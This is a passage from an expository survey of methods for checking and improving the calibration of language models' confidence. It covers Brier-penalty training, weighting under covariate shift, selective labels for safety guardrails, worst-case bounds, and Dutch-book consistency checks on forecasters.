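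Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. As with the rain forecasts, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives

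expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model scores highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right, which maximizes p², and states that answer's actual chance of being right, which makes the penalty zero.

Training on the Brier penalty alone would have a bad side effect. Here are the expected rewards for three possible answers to one question when the model states the correct chance for each:

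| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Unlikely guess | 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model would do best by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes that incentive. Some other proper scoring rules would not work as well. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty and the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, that answer's expected reward would be about −0.19, which is lower than the reward of 0 for an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence.

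Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering maths, science, common sense and trivia.

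| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone greatly improved accuracy on HotpotQA but barely changed it on the unfamiliar sets, where calibration got worse. With the Brier penalty, calibration error fell by about 94% on HotpotQA and by about half on the unfamiliar sets. From the HotpotQA result alone, one might have expected an error of about 3 points on the unfamiliar sets, but it was 21. Damani and colleagues say that the error on unfamiliar questions is still often high, and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

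### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Later methods have reduced this error. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model give two confidence estimates. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and training compares that estimate with whether the answer was correct.

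The researchers trained two models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They measured the calibration of the second estimate on more maths problems and on three unfamiliar datasets: GPQA (expert-level science questions), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). For comparison, they trained other versions of the models with a reward for correctness alone, and others with Damani and colleagues' reward.

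| Calibration error | Correctness only, 7 billion parameters | Damani and colleagues' reward, 7 billion | CALIBER, 7 billion | CALIBER, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.399 |

The larger model's result on GPQA is the best evidence here that calibration can carry over to a new subject. The model got 58% of the science questions right, compared with 82% of the maths problems, yet its calibration error was almost the same on both. But the GPQA set has only 198 questions, so the true error could be several points higher.

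On SimpleQA, both models got only about 5% of the questions right. The larger model's error of 0.399 implies that its average confidence was roughly 45%. Maths training may teach a model to detect when its reasoning is unreliable, which would help on GPQA. But it gives little practice at detecting when the model can't recall a fact, which SimpleQA mostly tests.

Other training methods in the study matched CALIBER on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. One was a simplified version of an earlier method, CoCA, which has the model state its confidence only before it starts reasoning. With the larger model, its calibration error on maths was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022. Its error was 0.190 on GPQA, against 0.025 for CALIBER, and 0.756 on SimpleQA, against 0.399.

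The published accuracy figures suggest why. Under CoCA, the model's confidence seems to have averaged about 80% on every dataset, which was close to its 83% accuracy on maths but far too high on SimpleQA. A developer who compared CoCA and CALIBER only by calibration error on maths would have found no reason to prefer either. There was a warning sign in the maths results, though, because CoCA's confidence was almost useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 compared with 0.80 for CALIBER.

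Even with that extra check, two predictors can look nearly the same on familiar questions and differ greatly in reliability elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two training targets, so that each estimate learned from the target meant for the other. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower calibration error on maths than the original, at 0.024, and an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.81 for the original. But its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.529, against 0.296 for the original.

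Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. A wrong answer lowers the reward more if the model was confident in that reasoning. After training on HotpotQA, a Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.06 on familiar questions and 0.16 on unfamiliar ones. Lee and Lee also retested Damani and colleagues' reward and got errors of 0.07 and 0.20, close to the original results.

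The maths results suggest that difficulty can matter as much as subject. Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths with their reward, and its error on three sets of maths problems averaged 0.10. When Lee and Lee's retest added three sets of competition problems, the average rose to 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 on entirely different subjects. The competition sets are small and the two studies may have trained their models differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the hard–easy effect, and training on a subject may not be enough to calibrate a model on that subject's hardest questions.

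None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest had 30 billion parameters, and the larger of the two CALIBER models did better than the smaller one on GPQA but not on TriviaQA or SimpleQA. The results are evidence about the training methods, but the exact errors could be quite different in current systems.

### Judging research proposals

Much of the work that people would like AI to do, such as deciding which research is worth doing, has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test kept only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which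 left 92 pairs.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at other work. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, since each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points.

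Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, choosing the preferred proposal 69% of the time. If all 74 were among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That could make a model do much worse than guessing on some pairs.

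The TASTE scores don't measure calibration. The models gave a probability that each proposal would be preferred, but the researchers used only which probability was higher, so 52% and 99% received the same credit. A model that scored near chance could be well calibrated if its probabilities were close to 50%.

It is also unclear how closely the researchers' preferences track the quality of the proposals. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals and choosing clearer cases raised agreement, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' research ideas with the papers that scientists later published. It treats this as a measure of how well models anticipate scientists' choices, and doesn't claim that matching those choices is better. A good idea that no scientist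 pursued would count as a mismatch.

### Why the tests need known answers

To test whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones, researchers have to score the hard answers. They therefore use hard questions whose answers they already know and withhold those answers until the test. They can instead score against a substitute such as expert opinion, as in TASTE, but then they measure agreement with the substitute.

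Even the unsupervised methods relied partly on correct answers. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose which layer of the model their probes should read and, for some probes, to decide whether a high score meant "true" or "false". Someone working on questions whose answers can't be checked would have to make these choices another way.

Test questions with hidden answers are a poorer stand-in for questions that people can't work out. A well-informed person would reach the right answer to most test questions, so a model that had learned to predict that person's conclusions would do as well on them as one that had learned to judge the truth. The models' answers would differ where well-informed people are wrong, but the test would rarely include such questions.

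The blog experiment partly avoids this problem because its answers came from what the bloggers had said about themselves and didn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the writing. Other records could provide similar tests, in which the answer is recorded but people are bad at inferring it from the evidence. These tests would be better evidence about questions beyond human judgement than more exam questions would, although each question would still need a recorded answer.

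The power grid's operators could run a similar experiment by training the guardrail on the results of changes it rated below 1%, then testing higher-rated changes on a replica of the grid, where an outage would harm nobody. Comparing the calibration errors would show how much the guardrail's estimates worsen above the 1% limit, at least for outages the replica can reproduce. If a blocked change would have caused an outage through equipment missing from the replica, the operators would record it as safe.

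## Reweighting checked questions to resemble unchecked ones

Unchecked questions often differ from checked ones in ways people can see without knowing the answers. For example, more of them may be about unfamiliar subjects. Statisticians can correct for this by giving extra weight to the checked questions that most resemble the unchecked ones. Similarly, pollsters who reach too few young people give more weight to the answers of those they do reach.

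### Importance weights

Suppose a model puts every claim at 80%, and people have checked 1,000 of its claims.

| | Routine | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Checked claims | 900 | 100 |
| Share of those that were true | 85% | 35% |
| Share of unchecked claims | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.22 | 8 |

Of the 1,000 checked claims, 765 routine ones and 35 novel ones were true, 800 in total, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But only 20% of the unchecked claims are routine, so the expected share of true claims among them is 45% (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.35).

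To get this figure directly from the checked claims, let p(x) be the share of checked claims that are of kind x, q(x) the share of unchecked claims of that kind, and a(x) the chance that a claim of that kind is true. Then

share of unchecked claims that are true = Σ q(x) a(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × a(x)

The last sum is an average over the checked claims, with each claim counted q(x)/p(x) times. This ratio, called the importance weight, is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for a routine claim and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a novel one. The true claims then have a total weight of 765 × 0.22 + 35 × 8, or about 450, out of 1,000.

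Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weights of this kind for fitting statistical models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) that exact weights also recover the average of any score, including the Brier score. In the example, the Brier score is 0.16 on the checked claims and 0.37 on the unchecked ones.

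The method requires overlap, meaning that every kind of question among the unchecked claims also appears among the checked ones. It also requires that the chance of being right on each kind of question be the same whether or not anyone checks. When only the mix of questions changes, statisticians call the change covariate shift. People can look for overlap by comparing the questions, but they can't test the second condition without answers to some of the unchecked ones.

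Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate depends mostly on the 100 novel claims. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155. The estimate is roughly as precise as one from 155 unweighted claims, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points instead of 2.5.

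With only two visible kinds of claim, the developer could simply have the model give 85% for routine claims and 35% for novel ones, which would be calibrated for any mix of the two. Weights are more useful for estimating average reliability, or when questions differ in too many ways to sort into a few groups. In the second case, developers often train a classifier to tell checked questions from unchecked ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a question an 89% chance of being unchecked, the odds are about 8 to 1 and the weight is 8. Training the classifier requires the questions but not their answers.

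### Questions that have no weight

Now suppose that 10% of the unchecked claims are about AI agents' hidden intentions, and that claims of this kind never resolve. The other 90% have the same mix as before. The checked claims about intentions would need a weight w for which

w × 0 = 0.1

No such number exists. The weighted average of the checked claims is still 45%, but it now describes only 90% of the unchecked claims. The other 10% are about intentions, and depending on how many of those are true, the overall share of true claims could be anywhere from 40.5% to 50.5%.

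The overlap between checked and unchecked questions depends on how finely the developer describes them. A developer who ignored the difference between routine and novel claims would give every question a weight of 1 and get an estimate of 80%, which is 35 points too high. But if the developer described every question in full, no unchecked question would match a checked one.

Pournaderi (2026) analyses this trade-off in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. Ignoring a feature never reduces the effective sample size, and it is harmless if the feature is unrelated to the answers. For example, if unchecked questions are longer but length doesn't affect accuracy, the developer can ignore length and get a more precise estimate. If the feature does affect accuracy, ignoring it can break the condition that accuracy is the same for checked and unchecked questions of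 the same kind. Weights based on the remaining features may then be unable to correct the error.

Keeping many features quickly shrinks the effective sample size. If ten independent features each halve it, 1,000 checked questions count as about one. A single feature with a bell-shaped distribution can shrink it nearly as much. If the feature's average is 2.5 standard deviations higher among unchecked questions, 1,000 checked questions count as about two. Pournaderi proves that this loss is inherent to the problem, at least for methods that set a cutoff on a fixed measure of error.

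### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For a numerical forecast, the forecaster records how far each checked forecast was from the truth and adds one error of infinite size to allow for the new case. The forecaster then finds the distance that covers 90% of these errors and extends the range that far on either side of the new forecast. The 90% guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the checked ones.

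Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to changes in the mix of questions by giving each past error its importance weight. The infinite error gets the new question's weight. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% range becomes infinite, so the user at least knows that too few checked questions resemble the new one. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, which had 500 checked cases and a severe shift, 38% of the new cases got infinite ranges. Using a single well-chosen combination of features reduced this to 8%, and the ranges still contained the truth 92.3% of the time.

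Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a shift. Without reweighting, the 90% ranges contained the truth 82.2% of the time. Using the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by a classifier raised it to 91.0%.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, did a similar test with a world model that predicts features of the next camera image as a robot arm moves. They drew the checked cases mostly from small movements and the new cases mostly from large ones. Prediction sets that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time did so only 55.0% of the time. Using estimated weights raised this to 90.9% but reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73. The model was the same throughout. Both conditions held by design, because Mittal and Gupta drew all the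 cases from the same 192 recorded movements and controlled how the mix changed.

The guarantee covers only the average over the new mix of questions. In the earlier example, 90% ranges could contain the truth for 98% of routine questions and 88% of novel ones. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that guaranteeing a 90% chance of containing the truth for each question, with no assumptions about the data, would generally make the average range infinitely long.

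The guarantee also assumes the weights are right. Mittal and Gupta show how much wrong weights can reduce coverage. If a developer thinks 70% of the unchecked questions are novel when 80% are, a tenth of the questions are in the wrong group, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

Weighting can be unstable in small samples, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), so developers sometimes cap large weights. A cap makes the results steadier but changes the mix of questions they represent. In the robot test, capping weights at 5 reduced coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%.

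### Correcting the probabilities themselves

Researchers have also applied weights directly to calibration. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains a forecaster on weighted examples, using a classifier to estimate the weights. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) sorts claims into bins and replaces the stated probability in each bin with the weighted share of claims that were true. In the example, the corrected figure would be 45% instead of 80%.

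If the weights are known and stay within fixed limits, the binning method's corrected probabilities provably become calibrated on the new mix as the number of checked claims grows. But the guaranteed limit on the error is proportional to the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. That ratio is 36 in the example, so the limit is about 1,300 times looser than with equal weights. With 1,000 claims, the limit is too loose to be useful, although the 45% estimate is accurate to within about 8 points. The same work calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and unrestricted.

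Even when the mix of unchecked questions is known, reweighting requires an assumption about how they differ from the checked ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares covariate shift with label shift. Under label shift, the share of true claims changes, but the mix of questions within the true claims and within the false claims stays the same. This might happen if a disease became more common while its symptoms stayed the same.

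Suppose 75% of the unchecked claims in the example are routine. Under covariate shift, 72.5% of them are true (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.35). Label shift instead assumes that true and false claims are routine as often as they were in the checked set, which was about 95.6% of the time for true claims and 67.5% for false ones. For 75% of the unchecked claims to be routine, only about 27% of them can be true. Both calculations use the same record and the same unchecked questions, so further analysis of them cannot settle which answer is right.

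Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Their method chooses a confidence cutoff so that the share of checked answers above it equals the model's accuracy on those answers. It then uses the share of unchecked answers above the same cutoff as its estimate of accuracy on the unchecked questions. In tests on images and other data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method would not help with a model that gives every claim 80% confidence, because the model's confidence would not distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

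*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves a similar limit for prediction sets. Without answers from the new questions or an assumption about how they relate to the old ones, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must sometimes produce almost useless sets. For true-or-false claims, in some cases it must answer "true or false" at least 80% of the time.

### Language models

The conditions are especially hard to meet for language models because a prompt can vary in many ways. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calls weighted conformal prediction "fundamentally limited" for this reason and recommends reducing prompts to a simpler description first.

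Afrin and Shihab tested weighting on language models acting as judges, which give the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted an adjustment to each judge's probabilities on one type of task, such as maths problems, and applied it to another, such as computer code. In an initial check on artificial data where both conditions held, weighting reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks, the average score was 0.362 with or without weights.

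Weighting failed on the real tasks because a classifier could tell the two tasks apart almost perfectly from the words in the questions. None of the checked questions looked like the new ones, so they all got very small weights. After Afrin and Shihab capped and rescaled these weights, they were nearly equal, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A large effective sample size usually means that the two sets of questions are similar, but here the sets showed no overlap. Describing the questions differently might have revealed some overlap.

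A few answers from the new task were more useful. The study used 16 of them to fit temperature scaling, which moves all of a judge's probabilities towards or away from 50%. This made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases. Fitting the same adjustment on the old task made them worse in 13% of cases, and fitting a more flexible adjustment there made them worse in 34%. These figures are rough because the study had only 40 questions per task and mostly small models. The method requires answers to some of the new questions, so it can't be used for kinds of question that nobody can check.

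*CORA* (2026), a system for blocking risky actions by AI agents that operate phones, uses a much simpler description of each case, weighting past cases mainly by which app was open. If an app accounts for 5% of past cases and 20% of current ones, its cases get a weight of 4. These weights are easy to estimate, but they assume that the risk within each app stays the same. An app missing from the past data also has no cases to weight. The developers don't claim that weighting fully restores the system's original guarantee.

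### When the decision determines what gets checked

Another problem for the power grid guardrail is that it blocks every change it rates above 1%, so its record contains no such changes to weight. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

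Medical researchers have known about a version of this problem since at least the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors may give only some patients a definitive test, which biases estimates of how well a cheaper test works.

Some questions can still be answered from such a record. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work with a lender that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no repayment record when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved. Similarly, the grid operators can use their record to see how many outages a stricter limit of 0.5% would have prevented, but not how many a looser limit of 2% would have caused.

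Lakkaraju and colleagues use this asymmetry in a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. To compare an algorithm with the stricter judge, the researchers have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The court knows what the remaining 80 did after release, so the researchers can compare their failure rate with that of the stricter judge's 80. The method requires the judges to have similar cases, and it can't evaluate an algorithm that would release more than 90 of every 100.

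Letting some blocked changes through doesn't necessarily give a fair sample. Suppose the guardrail gives each of 500 blocked changes a 3% chance of causing an outage. Operators let 200 of them through because an engineer has inspected those and thinks they are safe. Two of the 200 (1%) cause outages, while 13 of the other 300 (about 4.3%) would have caused outages if they had been let through.

| Changes rated at 3% | Number | Would cause an outage | Rate |
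|---|---|---|---|
| Operators override the block | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Block stands | 300 | 13 | 4.3% |
| All | 500 | 15 | 3.0% |

The guardrail is perfectly calibrated on the 500 changes, but the record makes its estimates look three times too high. Operators who trusted the record might raise the limit and allow more dangerous changes.

Weights could correct this if the operators had recorded what the engineer noticed and had let through some changes of every kind. Without such notes, the overridden and blocked changes may look the same in the records even though their risks differ. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information makes evaluations misleading. Even with full notes, the checked and unchecked changes might not overlap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*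 (2018) points out that some cases are so obvious that experts always make the decision that hides the outcome, so none of these cases are checked.

Randomising which cases come with the AI's advice can teach us more without releasing the most worrying ones, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose operators make the final decisions on 20,000 proposed changes and see the guardrail's estimate for a random half. The two halves should start with about the same number of dangerous changes, so if there are 120 outages in the half without advice and 50 in the half with it, the advice probably led operators to block about 70 more dangerous changes. If they blocked 400 more changes in total in the half with advice, about 330 of those extra blocks were unnecessary.

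The operators would not find out which blocks were unnecessary, or whether a 3% estimate was calibrated. They also couldn't work out exactly how well the guardrail would do if it made the decisions alone. As D'Amour explains, the trial can only put that figure within a range, whose width depends on how many changes the operators blocked and the guardrail would have allowed. (Randomly letting through some blocked changes would be more direct, if the operators could accept the risk.)

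### Bounds on the missing answers

Even without a defensible assumption about the unchecked answers, one can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 600 of them resolve, with 540 (90%) true. The other 400 could all be false or all be true, so the overall share of true answers is between 54% and 94%.

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for many problems with missing data. In Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), the general formula for this case is

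f × s ≤ overall share true ≤ f × s + (1 − s)

where s is the share of answers that resolve and f is the share of those that are true. The width of the range is 1 − s, the share that doesn't resolve. With ten times as many answers, the range would be just as wide if 40% still went unresolved.

These bounds apply to all 1,000 answers together. For the 400 unresolved answers alone, the range is 0% to 100%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that in 1953 the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

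The opposite extreme is to assume that the unresolved answers are as reliable as the resolved ones, which gives exactly 90%. Manski notes that the data can never refute this assumption. He calls the general trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the same reasoning to algorithms, giving a range when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information and a single figure when stronger assumptions hold.

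Between these extremes, an analyst can assume that g, the share of unresolved answers that are true, is within some limit d of the 90% observed among the resolved ones. The overall share of true answers is then 0.54 + 0.4 × g.

| Largest difference allowed | Unresolved answers that are true | All answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 90% |
| 5 points | 85% to 95% | 88% to 92% |
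| 10 points | 80% to 100% | 86% to 94% |
| 20 points | 70% to 100% | 82% to 94% |
| 40 points | 50% to 100% | 74% to 94% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 54% to 94% |

An analyst who isn't sure which limit to choose can work backwards from the decision. If a user needs at least 80% of all the answers to be true, at least 65% of the unresolved ones must be true. The user can then ask whether a difference of more than 25 points is plausible, which is easier to discuss than whether the model is calibrated everywhere.

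Differences between kinds of checkable question can help set that limit, but they don't prove anything about uncheckable ones. A small limit would be hard to defend for a model like the larger model trained with CALIBER, whose calibration error was 2 points on maths and 40 on obscure facts. Other assumptions can narrow the range from one side. For example, if the unresolved questions are at least as hard as the resolved ones, and the model is no more accurate on them, the overall share of correct answers is at most 90%.

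For rare events such as outages, a limit on the ratio between two risks is more useful than a limit on their difference in percentage points. Suppose the permitted changes to the grid cause outages 0.4% of the time, and engineers can show that blocked changes are at least as risky as permitted ones but no more than 20 times as risky. The average risk of a blocked change is then between 0.4% and 8%. Average estimates of 1%, 3% and 7% for the blocked changes would all fit within that range.

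## Testing a model's probabilities against one another

Weights and worst-case bounds both start from answers that somebody has checked. Researchers can also find some of a model's mistakes without any answers, by comparing its probabilities with one another. Suppose a guardrail gives a 60% chance that a blocked change would have caused an outage and a 60% chance that it wouldn't have. These figures are incoherent, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Researchers therefore know that at least one of the figures is wrong, even though nobody will ever learn what the change would have done.

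### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by imagining bets. In these bets, giving a claim a probability of 51% means being willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns 51% to a claim and 51% to its negation. This person would pay $1.02 for the two tickets, but exactly one of them will be worth $1, so they lose two cents whether or not the claim is true. If the probabilities added up to 98% instead, a bookmaker could profit by buying both tickets from this person.

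A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Any probabilities that break the rules allow a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that probabilities obeying the rules don't allow one, given some limits on which bets count.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes incoherence irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and might end up on the winning side of a Dutch book. These objections matter less for testing a world model, since nobody has to bet with it and the guaranteed profit is used only to measure how badly its probabilities conflict.

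That profit is the same whichever claims turn out to be true, so researchers can calculate it without the answers. Sometimes it also proves that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of 1,000 claims and 60% to each of their negations. Exactly half of these 2,000 statements are true, so the model's calibration error on them is 10 points. This holds even if nobody can check any of the claims, as long as each is either true or false. It is consistent with Wang's proof that nothing can replace outcomes in general, because a coherent model's probabilities contain no contradictions for an examiner to use.

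### Ten checks

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent forecasts even for simple pairs such as an event and its negation. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended this work to ten consistency checks and tested whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate.

They began with questions whose answers they knew, so they could measure both. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training cutoffs.

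GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions plus one asking whether both will happen and another asking whether either will. Random pairings can produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows, so the researchers kept the pairs whose questions a model rated most relevant to each other. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relationship.

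The forecasters, built from eight language models, answered every question separately. Most of them answered 500 sets for each check.

To score a set, Paleka and colleagues imagined a market whose opening prices are the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves the price of a claim from q to p earns log(p/q) if the claim is true and log((1−p)/(1−q)) if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss. The forecaster's score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives a to a claim and b to its negation, this works out as

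score = −2 log( √(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b) )

When a and b add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the score is 0. When a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and the score is about 0.01. The trader earns this profit whether the claim is true or false by moving the prices to 44.9% and 55.1%. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. The sum of 89% and 1% also misses 100% by 10 points, but this pair scores about 0.057. This suits a guardrail, for which the difference between a 1% risk and an 11% risk matters more than that between 50% and 60%.

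Failures were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the forecasting-site questions and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question.

### Do coherent forecasters predict better?

For each check, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecasters' incoherence and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column below shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the check.

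| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
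| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |

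The correlations range from 0.92 for conditional probabilities to −0.36 for negation. On the negation check, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. Combining all ten checks gave a correlation of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second measure of incoherence, based on a statistical test, gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 on the same two sets.

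Some of this correlation is probably because better models tend to do better on every measure. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the first pair of figures. Paleka and colleagues also had few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always predicting 50%.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether forcing GPT-4o-mini to be coherent would make its forecasts more accurate. Their program asked the model a question and its negation, then replaced the answers with the prices that the trader would choose. For example, it changed a forecast of 50%, paired with 60% for the negation, to 44.9%. Repeating the procedure made the model more coherent on negation, and a similar procedure worked for paraphrases, but neither reliably improved accuracy or coherence on the other checks.

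This is partly because the trader's profit is small. The logarithmic reward is a proper scoring rule, so the corrected pair is certain to score better than the original pair, but only by 0.01 in total. By comparison, a single forecast of 50% has a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. The improvement is also guaranteed only for the pair as a whole. If 50% was the right forecast and 60% was the mistake, the correction makes the first answer worse.

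Because the checks don't need answers, Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve by 2028. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used these to test a small Qwen model before and after training it on questions that had already resolved. Training reduced the average guaranteed profit by 15%. Results improved by 75% on the "and" check but got 46% worse on the negation check. Training on checkable questions can therefore make a model more coherent about questions that haven't resolved, though not on every check.

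### Newer models

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 and checked one rule at a time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and searched for the most profitable Dutch book across all of each model's answers.

The researchers showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "the lowest range" or "either of the middle two", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so it couldn't see its other answers.

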